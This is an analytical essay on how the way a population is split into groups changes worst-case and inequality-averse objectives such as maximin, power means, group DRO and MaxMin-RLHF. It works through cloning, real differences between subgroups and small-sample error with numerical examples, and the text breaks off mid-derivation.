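# Splitting a population into small groups under worst-case and inequality-averse objectives

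## What the objectives do with groups, and one example to work with

Machine-learning systems and public budgets often serve some people better than others. A face recognizer, for example, makes more mistakes on some people than on others, and a chatbot learns from the ratings of people who disagree. One common remedy is to divide the population into groups, score how well each group fares, and direct effort to the group with the lowest score. Economists and philosophers call this the maximin or egalitarian rule. Machine-learning researchers usually call it group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO.

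The remedy requires someone to list the groups. Suppose two constituencies (sets of people with shared interests) are equally large and equally well off, but the designer lists one as a single group and the other as fifty. The second constituency then has fifty entries, rather than one, in the comparison that finds the lowest score. Whether the fifty entries bring extra priority, and how much, depends on the form of the objective, whether the fifty groups really differ, and how well they have been measured.

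### Scores, groups and exponents

Welfare is a positive score, higher being better: the share of a group's questions that a model answers correctly, say, or the rating its members give the answers. Loss is a fixed constant minus welfare, so lower is better. A group is a unit whose average welfare or loss enters the objective separately. Write u_g for the average welfare of group g and L_g for its average loss. Maximin picks the policy that makes

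min_g u_g

as large as possible. Group DRO trains a model to make

max_g L_g

as small as possible. Since loss is a constant minus welfare, the two problems have the same solution.

The objectives average the scores within each group, so a gain to the best-off member offsets an equal loss to the worst-off one. They give priority to the badly off only when comparing groups, which is why it matters so much how the population is divided.

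Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) derive the group DRO formula in another way in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They assume that the population a model is used on after training could be any mixture of the listed groups. The worst mixture for a given model puts all its weight on one group, so the worst-case loss over mixtures equals the largest group loss. On this reading, listing the groups amounts to predicting how the population could shift.

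Maximin is the extreme member of a family. The power mean with exponent p is

M_p = (Σ w_g u_g^p)^(1/p),

where the weights w_g add up to one. At p = 1 it is the ordinary weighted average. At p = 0 the formula breaks down, but its limit is the geometric mean, which economists call Nash welfare; p = −1 gives the harmonic mean; and as p falls without bound, M_p approaches the lowest u_g. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, shows that a handful of fairly mild axioms leave the power means as the only candidates. One further axiom, that evening out welfare around an unchanged average must never lower the aggregate, restricts p to 1 or below.

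In our example, three groups contain 10%, 30% and 60% of the people and have average welfare 2, 4 and 8, respectively. Equal group weighting gives each group a weight of one third, whatever its size, while population weighting gives each group a weight equal to its share of the people.

| Exponent p | M_p, equal weights | Weight shares (groups at 2, 4, 8) | M_p, population weights | Weight shares (groups at 2, 4, 8) |
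|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.67 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 6.20 | 10%, 30%, 60% |
| 0 | 4.00 | 57%, 29%, 14% | 5.66 | 25%, 37.5%, 37.5% |
| −1 | 3.43 | 76%, 19%, 5% | 5.00 | 47%, 35%, 18% |
| maximin limit | 2 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 2 | 100%, 0%, 0% |

The weight share of a group is the fraction of the objective's sensitivity to improvements that falls on it. Raise u_g slightly, see how much M_p rises, and divide by the total over all groups. For the power mean this comes to

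w_g u_g^(p−1) / Σ_h w_h u_h^(p−1),

and a constituency's weight share is the sum over its groups. It is the most useful single number for an auditor, because it says where the objective pushes. It doesn't say where the effort will end up, which also depends on how hard each group is to help.

In the table, equal weights favour small groups even at p = 1, where there is no aversion to inequality. The group at 2 has a sixth as many members as the group at 8 but the same share of the weight, so each of its members counts six times as much. In the maximin limit the weights drop out, so a designer who relies on population weights to keep small groups in proportion loses that protection on moving to maximin.

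The choice of zero on the welfare scale can also change which outcome ranks higher. With two equally weighted groups and p = 0, welfare of 4.1 for both beats welfare of 2 and 8 (geometric means of 4.1 and 4). Adding one point to every score reverses the ranking (5.1 against about 5.2). Changing the unit does not affect how a power mean ranks outcomes, but moving the zero can, except with the plain average and the minimum. For a similar reason, Cousins finds that minimizing a power mean of losses is in general a different problem from maximizing a power mean of welfare, again except for the average and the worst case.

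### Where the objectives come from

John Rawls's difference principle holds that social and economic inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, point out that Rawls meant a group, with some adding together of its members' benefits, although most readers take the principle to be about the worst-off person. They also note that he called defining this group the principle's "serious difficulty". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, his early candidates were people with half the median income and people with the income and wealth of unskilled workers. He accepted that any such line would be "to a certain extent ad hoc".

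Tungodden and Vallentyne are not satisfied with that, and they show that the line is hard to draw in a principled way. If the cutoff moves with the distribution (everyone below the average, for instance) and the ranking of alternatives must avoid cycles, then under a few further plausible conditions the principle can never rank one arrangement above another that gives the worst-off person more. The group version therefore mostly reduces to the individual one. Machine-learning objectives avoid this by fixing the list of groups in advance, but they still average within groups whose borders are ad hoc.

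The rule entered the training of language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted reward. If one reward model learns from everybody's pooled comparisons, the result optimizes an implicit aggregation rule, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show in *MaxMin-RLHF* that the pooled model fits an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. They instead learn a separate reward model for each group of annotators, then train the language model for whichever group currently has the lowest expected reward.

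The paper cites the egalitarian rule as maximizing the minimum utility of all individuals, but the minimum in its formula is over subpopulations. The substitution is understandable, since a handful of comparisons from one annotator is little data for fitting a reward model. It also makes the list of groups matter, because groups can be split further, whereas a list with a separate entry for every person could not be.

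Other work studies objectives between the average and the minimum. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, use the weighted power mean with p ≤ 1 as an RLHF objective and connect its worst-case end to MaxMin-RLHF. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) covers average, Nash and worst-off objectives across several parties. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, warn that the best policy can be highly sensitive to p. It is less clear how far these objectives have spread. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, call MaxMin-RLHF the de facto framework for fairness across groups with diverse preferences, but their claim is about research papers. According to the economics survey, some of the links between RLHF and social choice are still at the preprint stage.

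### Constituencies A and B

The example has 10,000 people in two constituencies, A and B, of 5,000 each. Each person supplies one welfare score. The 10,000 are a random sample of the much larger public that the system will serve, and "true average" means the average over that public. The true average welfare is 5 in both constituencies, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 1. Someone divides A into k smaller groups of equal size, called fragments, and leaves B whole. If the division is unrelated to welfare, every fragment also has a true average of 5 and is therefore a clone of A.

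Before any split, each constituency has a weight share of one half, under either kind of weights and at any finite p. That half is the baseline for judging what a split does. (At the maximin limit an exact tie leaves the share undefined. Measured scores almost never tie, though, and the lowest one takes everything.)

Measured scores differ from true ones by chance, and the standard error gives the typical size of the difference:

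standard error = person-to-person standard deviation / √(number of people sampled).

The standard error for B is 1/√5,000, or about 0.014. A fragment of A contains 5,000/k people, so its standard error is √(k/5,000), which is 0.032 for five fragments, 0.1 for fifty, and 0.32 for five hundred. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) found the same growth in real data. They randomly split a fixed set of test examples for a language task into up to ten groups and compared prompts for a language model on each division. The average difference between prompts stayed the same, while the uncertainty intervals widened roughly in proportion to √k.

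With these numbers fixed, a split of A can matter by three routes.

The first is counting. Under equal group weights, A now fills k of the k + 1 equally weighted places in the objective. This happens even without differences in welfare or measurement error. Population weights are the obvious guard, and Cousins defends them because they leave the aggregate unchanged when a group splits into subgroups of equal welfare.

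The fragments may really differ from one another. If A contains people who fare worse than 5, a division that happens to gather them together gives the objective a lower input, which accurately reflects how that fragment fares.

The remaining problem is chance error. Fifty clones of A, each with a standard error of 0.1, will show different scores, and the lowest will usually be well below 5. Marchenko and Somov note that the minimum of noisy estimates is, on average, lower than the true minimum. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) documents the same bias in prediction methods designed to include the right answer at least 90% of the time in every group. Measured coverage in the worst group was between 85.6% and 88.4%, partly because the lowest of several noisy figures tends to be too low even when true coverage is at least 90% in every group.

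All three can operate in one data set, and the objective depends only on the scores and the weights, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Yet they call for opposite responses, because the designer wanted extra priority for people who really are worse off, while extra priority that A gets from counting or chance error has no justification that B's members would have to accept.

A constituency can split deliberately, for example by registering as fifty associations instead of one, but many splits are accidental. The clustering step in MaxMin-RLHF assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, refits the models, and repeats. The number of clusters is an input, so one constituency may end up as a single cluster or as several without anybody intending it. Benchmarks also fix the number of groups. The three that Marchenko and Somov studied have eight identities,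 ten genres and six languages because their builders sorted the data that way. Intent doesn't change the arithmetic, but it affects the remedy, because people who split on purpose will respond to whatever rule the designer adopts next.

### Why designers want fine groups

A designer who responds to these problems by listing only a few large groups can miss poor results for smaller groups within them. Sagawa and colleagues assembled a set of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. A network with standard training classified 97.3% of test pictures correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark and the groups were combinations of hair colour and gender,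 the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The same can happen with preference data. When Chakraborty and colleagues trained one reward model on two camps of simulated annotators in a ratio of ten to one, its accuracy was 71.6% for the larger camp and 42%, which is worse than chance, for the smaller.

One change to the A-and-B example shows the same thing. Let 100 of A's 5,000 members belong to a minority whose true average welfare is 3, and let the rest average 5.04, so that A's overall average is still 5. If A is listed as one group, it looks exactly like B, and the objective will direct nothing to the 100, however low the exponent, because their scores are averaged with everyone else's before the objective applies.

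Finding such people requires dividing the population into small groups, often by several attributes at once. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) observes that even moderately large evaluation sets leave very few people in each combination of attributes. The plain average of a small group is unbiased, as *SureMap* (2024) points out, but it can be a poor estimate. How much this matters depends on the size of the gap. In a group of 100, where the standard error is 0.1, a shortfall of two points is unmistakable, but a shortfall of a tenth of a point is only as large as the standard error.

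## Calculating the effect of a split when every group's welfare is known

Suppose the designer knows every group's true average welfare, so there is no chance error. A split then affects the objective only through the number of groups counted and the real differences between fragments. The derivative of the power mean gives the size of each effect.

### Deriving the weight of a group

Write S for the sum Σ w_h u_h^p, so that M_p = S^(1/p). If group g's welfare rises slightly, the chain rule gives the response of the aggregate:

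∂M_p/∂u_g = (1/p) · S^(1/p − 1) · p · w_g u_g^(p−1) = w_g u_g^(p−1) / M_p^(p−1).

Cousins (2023), in *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare*, gives the same expression. The denominator is the same for every group, so dividing by the total cancels it and leaves the weight share. We call the numerator, w_g u_g^(p−1), the group's raw weight. The designer chooses w_g, and for a given p the factor u_g^(p−1) depends only on the group's welfare. Halving a group's welfare doubles its raw weight at p = 0, quadruples it at p = −1 and multiplies it by 1,024 at p = −9.

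### Clones under equal weights

If A is split into k clones and B is left whole, every clone has A's old average, u_A, and each of the k + 1 groups has w = 1/(k + 1). The clones' raw weights add up to k·u_A^(p−1)/(k + 1), and B's raw weight is u_B^(p−1)/(k + 1), so the split multiplies A's weight relative to B's by exactly k. When both constituencies average 5, splitting A into ten clones raises its share of the weight from 50% to 91%, and splitting it into fifty raises it to 98%, at every finite exponent.

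That makes the problem look equally bad at every exponent, which is misleading. It helps to ask how much worse off an unsplit A would have to look to get the same priority. Call that level u′, set u′^(p−1) equal to k·u_A^(p−1), and solve:

u′ = u_A · k^(−1/(1−p)).

Suppose the designer can move welfare between A and B one for one, keeping the overall average at 5. Transfers to A raise the objective until the two constituencies' raw weights are equal, which happens when A's average is B's multiplied by the same factor, k^(1/(1−p)).

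| Exponent p | Ten clones equal multiplying A's apparent welfare by | A's and B's averages after the transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 9.1 and 0.9 |
| −1 | 0.32 | 7.6 and 2.4 |
| −9 | 0.79 | 5.6 and 4.4 |
| exact maximin | 1 (no effect) | 5 and 5 |

At p = 1 nothing stops the transfers, and A ends up with everything. Strong priority for the worst-off makes cloning less profitable. At a low exponent, raw weight responds so steeply to welfare that B needs to fall only slightly behind A to regain priority. At exact maximin, cloning has no effect, because repeating a group's welfare doesn't change the minimum.

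*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proves a related result for finite exponents, in the setting of dividing a limited budget among subgroups. For any fixed positive weights, if the exponent p is low enough, maximizing either the weighted or the unweighted power mean gives the maximin allocation. Cloning A under equal weights amounts to raising A's total weight to k/(k + 1), so cloning also stops affecting the allocation when p is low enough. The required p can be very low, though; for ten clones to be worth less than 1% of A's welfare, it has to be below about −230.

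Decision theorists met a similar problem in choice under ignorance, where possible states of the world take the place of groups. The review *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) sets out four axioms from Arrow and Hurwicz, one of which requires that deleting a duplicate state not change which actions are best. The Laplace rule, which averages over the states with equal weights, violates this axiom. Under some regularity assumptions, the four axioms allow only rules that depend only on the best and worst outcomes of each action. This result is uncomfortable when applied to groups, because a designer who has no weights to use and wants duplicate groups to have no effect is pushed towards ignoring everyone between the extremes.

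### The smoothed maximum

The largest group loss has a kink wherever the worst-off group changes, so some training methods replace it with a smooth approximation,

(1/β) · ln Σ_g exp(β·L_g),

which approaches the maximum as β grows. Here k clones with loss L contribute k·exp(βL) to the sum. Since k = exp(ln k), that is the same as exp(β·(L + ln(k)/β)). The clones therefore count exactly like one group whose loss is higher by ln(k)/β.

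For ten clones the addition is 2.3 at β = 1, 0.23 at β = 10 and 0.023 at β = 100. In the running example, fifty clones at β = 10 add 0.39, so B's average would have to fall from 5 to 4.61 for B to have as much weight as A. The smooth version behaves like maximin only when ln(k)/β is smaller than the smallest gap in welfare that matters. If that gap is 0.1 and there may be fifty clones, β has to exceed 39.

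Some versions average over the groups instead of adding them up. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) does this with weight 1/N for each of N groups. Dividing by N subtracts the same ln(N)/β whichever group is worst off, so A keeps its advantage of ln(k)/β over B. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) weights the groups by size, which makes each group's weight in the gradient proportional to its number of members times exp(β·loss). The k clones each have 1/k of A's members, so their combined weight equals A's weight before the split.

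The advantage clones receive is proportional under a power mean and a fixed amount of loss under the smoothed maximum. That fixed amount does not depend on where the scale's zero is, but it does depend on the unit. Switching from fractions to percentage points without adjusting β makes the objective a hundred times more sharply focused on the worst-off group.

### Why clones do nothing under population weights

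Under population weights, each of k equal clones of A gets weight w_A/k. Their raw weights add up to k·(w_A/k)·u_A^(p−1) = w_A·u_A^(p−1), which is A's raw weight before the split.

Cousins makes this property one of the axioms behind the power means, under the name "weighted decomposability", and calls it and a companion axiom about symmetry "so natural, it would be perverse not to assume them". The axiom requires only that the fragments' total weight equal the original group's weight, whatever that weight is. A designer who had given A half the weight for some other reason could also satisfy it by dividing that half among the fragments. Resetting every weight to 1/(k + 1) after a split violates it.

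There is also an argument for weighting groups by population. In *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026) sort people into "types" by circumstances beyond their control, such as their parents' income. They first give types of equal size equal weight, and then require that splitting a type into two with the same income distribution leave social welfare unchanged. In their example, 20% of people have rich parents and 80% have poor ones. Suppose we split the 80% into four equally large types with the same income distribution. Each of the five types now has a fifth of the weight, so the four types with poor parents together have 80% of it. Anyone who gives equally large types equal weight, and agrees that such a split should not change social welfare, is therefore committed to population weights.

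Their welfare function is a smoothed minimum with population weights, −(1/θ)·ln Σ q_s exp(−θU_s), where q_s is a type's share of the people, U_s its welfare and θ the aversion to unequal opportunity. They show that it equals the lowest total an imaginary adversary can reach by choosing weights over the types, where the total is weighted average welfare plus a penalty for departing from the population shares. The penalty is 1/θ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of proportions is from another. Cloning A doesn't help the adversary, because A's population share is divided among the clones. Under equal weights, however, the penalty is measured from equal shares for all the listed groups, so listing A as more groups raises A's combined share in that starting point.

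Replication invariance sounds similar but requires much less, because it concerns only copying the whole population. As *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) states it, if one distribution is at least as good as another, k copies of the first must be at least as good as k copies of the second. Equal-weight power means pass this test. Duplicating both A and B leaves each constituency with half the weight, but duplicating only A gives its constituency two thirds. An auditor who checks an objective by duplicating the entire list will therefore miss the problem.

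In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues trained image and text classifiers with many different groupings, including some in which they split every group randomly in half. The halving made little difference to performance, either under group DRO or under a method that samples all groups equally often. They attribute this mainly to the methods' stability when there are many groups, and infer that finer division is unlikely to do harm. But this result is easy to misread, because halving every group is close to replication and leaves the constituencies' relative weights unchanged. Better evidence comes from an uneven split, in which they divided comments that mention gender into those that mention men and those that mention another gender. They found no significant difference there either, but they measured overall performance on a balanced test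 set, which doesn't show whether the divided category gained at another's expense.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) uses "clone" to mean near-duplicate answers among the alternatives that people compare, rather than duplicated groups of people.

### Fragments that really differ

Now let A's two halves have averages of 4 and 6. With a person-to-person standard deviation of 1, this is the widest gap that two equal halves can have: everyone in one half scores exactly 4 and everyone in the other exactly 6. Use population weights, so that counting plays no part, and take p = −1, so that raw weight is proportional to 1/u². Leaving out the common factor w_A, A's raw weight is

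- unsplit: 1/5² = 0.0400
- split: ½ · (1/4² + 1/6²) = 0.0451

which is about 13% more. A's weight share rises from 50% to 53%.

The reason is that u^(p−1) is a convex function of u whenever p is below 1. Its second derivative, (p−1)(p−2)·u^(p−3), is positive, and by Jensen's inequality the average of a convex function over unequal values is higher than the function at their average. The half at 4 gains more raw weight than the half at 6 loses. The same goes for any number of fragments of any sizes, provided their averages are not all equal. When the differences are small, the proportional increase is roughly

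½ · (1−p)(2−p) · (standard deviation between fragments / A's average)².

This approximation gives 12% for the example, close to the exact figure, and implies that doubling the gap roughly quadruples the effect. It becomes inaccurate at very low exponents. At p = −9, the exact multiple is 4.7 and A's share is 83%.

At p = −1, the split mostly shifts weight within A. The half at 4 rises from 25% of the weight to 37%, the half at 6 falls from 25% to 16%, and B falls from 50% to 47%. Saying that A gains from the split is therefore a little misleading, since its better-off half had more priority before the split. Under equal weights, the two effects multiply. A has two entries instead of one, and the real difference between its halves contributes a factor of 1.13, so A's weight relative to B is 2.26 times what it was and its share is 69%.

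The minority of 100 within A has a true average of 3. Listed separately under population weights with p = −1, it gets 2.8% of the weight while making up 1% of the people. Equal weights would give it 58%, and maximin would give it all the weight. Population weights protect completely against clones, but they give only modest priority to a small group that really is badly off.

Even so, a small group can strongly affect the aggregate despite its low population weight. Cousins shows that for negative p, as a group's welfare approaches zero, the change in the aggregate per unit change in that group's welfare approaches (1/w_g)^(1/|p|), which is larger for smaller groups. For a group with 1% of the weight and p = −1, this limit is 100, so a tiny gain for the group when its welfare is near zero raises the aggregate by about a hundred times as much. If a group's welfare is exactly zero and p ≤ 0,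 the aggregate can rise only if that group's welfare rises, which Cousins describes as a form of "minority rule".

Splitting a group into parts with unequal welfare also changes the reported level of welfare. With A's halves at 4 and 6 and B at 5, the population-weighted harmonic mean falls from 5 to 4.90, although nobody's welfare has changed. Wienand and colleagues similarly approximate their own measure as average welfare minus θ/2 times the variance between types. A designer who refines the list of groups between two annual reports could therefore record a decline that never happened. Economists face the same problem when they measure inequality between groups. In *Re-Interpreting Sub-Group Inequality Decompositions*, Elbers, Lanjouw and colleagues address it by comparing the observed between-group inequality with the maximum possible for the same number of groups and relative sizes.

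### Finer lists and the minimum

Under maximin, the same split has a much larger effect. Before the split, A and B tie with welfare 5. Afterwards, the half of A with welfare 4 gets all the weight, regardless of how many people it contains.

Refining a partition means dividing some of its groups further while keeping all the old boundaries. For a given policy, this cannot raise the minimum group average. The worst-off group's average welfare is a weighted average of its fragments' averages, so at least one fragment's average is no higher than the group's. The minimum stays the same if those fragments all have the same average and no fragment of another group falls lower. With one person per group, the minimum is the welfare of the worst-off person.

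The finer list gives a stronger guarantee, because a floor that holds for every fragment also holds for every constituency, but providing it can require large losses for other people. Suppose one policy gives A's halves 4 and 6 and gives B 5, while an alternative gives everybody 4.5. With two groups listed, maximin ranks the first policy higher (a minimum of 5 against 4.5). With three, it ranks the second higher (4.5 against 4). Switching to the second policy gives the 2,500 people in A's worse-off half an extra half point each, while A's other 2,500 lose a point and a half each and B's 5,000 members lose half a point each. Some egalitarians would accept that trade-off, but the designer should know that it results from splitting A.

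### Discovery or choice of boundaries

Welfare here is known exactly, so the people at 4 really do fare worse than 5, and the old list did not show this. Alloula and colleagues cite a real case in which the performance of clinical risk models often varied more within four commonly used ethnic groups than between them.

But a real shortfall in A is a reason to favour A over B only if B does not contain a similar shortfall. Suppose welfare in both constituencies is normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the lowest-scoring tenth of A is listed as a separate group. That group's average will be about 3.2. The lowest tenth of B is just as badly off, but its members are counted in a group that averages 5, so maximin gives everything to A's fragment and nothing to them. If only the lowest hundredth of A were separated, its average would be about 2.3. Any constituency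 whose members differ in welfare contains a fragment below its own average, and whoever draws the boundaries can seek out that fragment and separate it. The natural check is to divide B by the same rule. If B also contains people who are equally badly off, A's extra priority came from how the boundaries were drawn.

Wienand and colleagues limit the choice in advance by admitting only circumstances that people could not control. They also test whether it matters how finely they divide the population. When they compared Americans born in each decade from the 1940s to the 1980s, replacing detailed levels of parental income with five bands did not change the welfare ranking of the cohorts. An auditor can run the same kind of test on a list of groups, though a stable ranking of whole societies is less reassuring than a stable choice of who is worst off.

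A fragment can also have a high loss that prioritizing it in training would not reduce. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) considers groups whose data contain different tests. Even when two groups come from the same population, the one with extra tests can reach a loss at least as low as the other's, and often lower, because the model has more information. Group DRO could then concentrate on the group with fewer tests long after the model had learned all it could about them. The paper instead measures each group's excess loss, meaning its loss above the lowest that the model class can achieve for that group. This is a sensible way to direct training, but it doesn't measure how well each group is served. People with fewer tests on record still get worse predictions, and more testing would help them.

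The groups that reveal a gap in accuracy are not necessarily the ones that help close it. Alloula and colleagues built data in which a misleading attribute, such as a pacemaker in a chest X-ray, usually went together with the label to be predicted. This association held for 95% of one subgroup and 80% of another, and it disappeared in the test data. Without any correction, accuracy in the worse-off subgroup was 70.5%. Grouping the training data by these two subgroups, between which the disparity had appeared, lowered that accuracy slightly to 69.4%, averaged over group DRO and resampling. Grouping by combinations of the attribute and the label raised it to 77.9%, because those groups let training counteract the misleading association.

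### Weight shares by objective and type of split

In the table, A starts with half the weight and B stays whole at 5. The smoothed maximum has β = 1.

| Objective | A's share after a split into ten clones at 5 | A's share after a split into halves at 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, equal weights | 91% | 67% |
| Plain average, population weights | 50% | 50% |
| Power mean with p = −1, equal weights | 91% | 69% |
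| Power mean with p = −1, population weights | 50% | 53% |
| Smoothed maximum, equal weights | 91% | 76% |
| Smoothed maximum, population weights | 50% | 61% |
| Exact maximin or group DRO | still tied with B | 100%, all on the half at 4 |

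## Calculating how much priority small samples add

In the last table, ten clones of A tied with B under exact maximin because the designer knew every group's true average. In practice, designers have only measured averages, so some group comes last even when everybody is equally well off, and a small group comes last more often than a large one.

### How far the lowest score falls below the truth

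If σ is the person-to-person standard deviation and n_A is the number of people sampled from A, then A's standard error is σ/√n_A. Splitting A into k equal fragments makes each fragment's standard error √k times as large as A's, because each fragment contains only n_A/k sampled people.

According to Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, people got this square root wrong for almost 600 years. His account starts in 1150 with the trial of the pyx, in which English officials weighed a batch of new coins, say 100, against a standard. They made the allowance for 100 coins a hundred times the allowance for one. About ten times would have been right, because errors in separate coins partly cancel. The excess let someone at the mint pick out the overweight coins, recast them at the proper weight and keep the spare gold. Wainer credits the correct formula to Abraham de Moivre, who described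 it in 1730.

The standard error describes one group, whereas maximin responds to the lowest of many. Suppose k groups have the same true average and independent, normally distributed errors, measured in standard errors. The probability density of the largest error at x is k·φ(x)·Φ(x)^(k−1), where φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the chance that a single error is below x. (Any of the k groups could have the largest error, and the other k − 1 must all fall below it.) The average of the largest error is therefore

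c_k = k ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx.

The normal curve is symmetric, so the lowest measured average among A's k fragments is expected to fall c_k standard errors below the true average, a shortfall of c_k · √k · σ/√n_A.

Evaluating the integral generally requires a computer. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives a few lines of code and a table of the expected gap between the highest and lowest of n values, which is twice c_n. The gap is 2.326 for five values and 4.498 for fifty, so c_5 is 1.16 and c_50 is 2.25. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) reports a c_500 of 3.04. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that can be worked out on a pocket calculator, c_k ≈ (0.2069 · ln ln k + 0.942)^4,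 for 2 to 100 million groups.

In the running example σ is 1, every fragment is a clone with a true average of 5, and B's standard error is 0.014.

| Fragments of A | People in each | Standard error | c_k | Average shortfall of A's lowest fragment | Chance that B has the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.014 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.020 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 30% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 1.16 | 0.04 | 7% |
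| 10 | 500 | 0.045 | 1.54 | 0.07 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 100 | 0.10 | 2.25 | 0.22 | under 1 in 10 billion |
| 500 | 10 | 0.32 | 3.04 | 0.96 | smaller still |

When k is large, c_k grows roughly as √(2 ln k), so the shortfall grows roughly as √(k · ln k). Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, shows that √(2 ln k) standard errors is also an upper bound on the average. The bound holds even if the errors are not independent, so it still applies when fragments overlap or share raters. But it is a poor estimate, giving 2.80 for fifty groups and 3.53 for five hundred, and DasGupta and colleagues urge people to stop using it unless the number of groups is "fantastically large".

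Most of the growth in the table comes from sampling fewer people from each fragment. Between 5 and 500 fragments, c_k rises by a factor of 2.6, while the standard error rises by a factor of ten. If the designer instead interviewed 5,000 people from each of fifty fragments, the lowest estimate would be only about 0.03 too low.

Auctions show what happens when only the number of estimates grows. Bidders guess independently what something is worth, and the most optimistic one wins and tends to overpay. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of classroom auctions in which a jar worth $8.00 drew an average winning bid of $10.01. In the same review, bidders made some profit when only three or four competed, but took losses with six or seven. Splitting A is more damaging than adding bidders, because each additional fragment also leaves fewer people in all the others, which makes their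 estimates less reliable.

### How badly off B must be to come last

If all fifty-one groups had the same true average and equally noisy scores, B would come last about once in 51 samples. In the example, B almost never comes last because its score is very accurate, and this puts its members at a disadvantage. B's score stays within a few hundredths of 5, while the lowest score among A's fifty fragments is usually near 4.78.

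An auditor can express this as a welfare gap. According to DasGupta and colleagues, the most extreme of fifty normal errors has a median of 2.20 standard errors, or 0.22 points here. So B's true average would have to drop from 5 to about 4.78 before B had an even chance of coming last. With five hundred fragments, it would have to drop to about 4.05. In that case, even if all 5,000 people in B were 0.9 points worse off than A, almost a full person-to-person standard deviation, maximin would still usually give priority to a group of ten people in A who are no worse off than the rest of A.

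The same errors can hide people in A who do need help. If one of the fifty fragments has a true average of 4.8 and the other forty-nine stay at 5, the fragment at 4.8 gets the lowest score in only about 42% of samples. In the rest, one of the other fragments scores lower and takes its place. This problem doesn't affect a shortfall as large as that of the minority of 100 people, whose true average is 3.

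These figures assume roughly normal errors. That is reasonable for averages over 100 people, but less so for groups of ten with very skewed individual scores, for example when most people report no harm and a few report a great deal.

### Small groups at both ends of the ranking

Chance error is symmetric, so small groups should be over-represented among the best scores as well as the worst. Wainer and Harris Zwerling checked this with fifth-grade test scores from 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Six of the fifty highest-scoring schools were among the fifty smallest (3% of the total), about four times the number expected if size made no difference. Nine of the fifty lowest-scoring schools were also among the fifty smallest. Across all the schools, size had almost no relation to fifth-grade scores.

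Looking at only one end of a ranking can mislead, and Wainer argues that this happened with small schools. Supporters pointed to small schools' large share of the top performers, and foundations paid to break up big schools. Wainer also reports that the highest and lowest kidney cancer rates are both found in thinly populated American counties. A county of 100 people with no kidney cancer deaths has one of the lowest rates in the country, and a single death would give it one of the highest.

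Maximin gives priority to whichever group scores lowest. If one of A's clones scores 0.2 too low, it gains priority, but if another scores 0.2 too high, A loses none, because the designer is already attending to A's lowest-scoring clone. Errors that average out to zero therefore give A a lasting advantage. The group that benefits may change with each new survey, but it will nearly always be one of A's clones.

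*Decision System Engineering* describes the same effect in selection, where it occurs among the highest scores. A fixed cut-off on raw scores admits too many candidates from a group with noisier scores, and those it admits are worse. The bias reverses if the selector first pulls noisy scores towards the average, a technique called shrinkage.

The square-root rule seems to explain only part of the noise in school test results. The Shanker Institute's *Sample Size And Volatility In School Accountability Systems* compares changes in the proficiency rates of New York City schools between 2013 and 2014. Schools with fewer than 200 tested students moved by an average of 6.7 percentage points, up or down, against 4.5 points for schools with at least 500, a ratio of about 1.5. If sampling error explained all the movement, the ratio would be at least √(500/200), or about 1.6, and higher for the many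 schools further from those limits. The rest of the movement seems to come from things that don't shrink as the sample grows, such as a real change in teaching or a flu outbreak in the week of the test.

A disturbance that affects all of A equally moves all its fragments together, so splitting A doesn't enlarge that part of the error. An auditor who applies √k to the total year-to-year variation will therefore overstate the effect of the split.

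The calculations so far assume that nobody looked at the scores before drawing the boundaries. Searching the data for a badly-off group produces larger errors. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) simulated clinical trials in which three algorithms looked for patients whom a treatment harmed. Estimates from the same data that the algorithm had searched overstated the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly bad outcomes arrive with and without treatment, by 57% to 63%. Estimates for the truly harmed patients overstated it by only 5% to 13%, so most of the exaggeration came from the search.

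### Chance error under a power mean

At a finite exponent the lowest score doesn't take all the weight, so chance error matters less. We can use population weights to remove the counting effect. Write a fragment's measured average as u_A + e, where the chance error e has mean zero and variance kσ²/n_A. The fragment's raw weight is proportional to (u_A + e)^(p−1). To second order,

(u_A + e)^(p−1) ≈ u_A^(p−1) · [1 − (1−p)·e/u_A + ½(1−p)(2−p)·e²/u_A²].

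Averaged over possible samples, the middle term vanishes and e² becomes the variance. The expected proportional increase in A's raw weight is therefore

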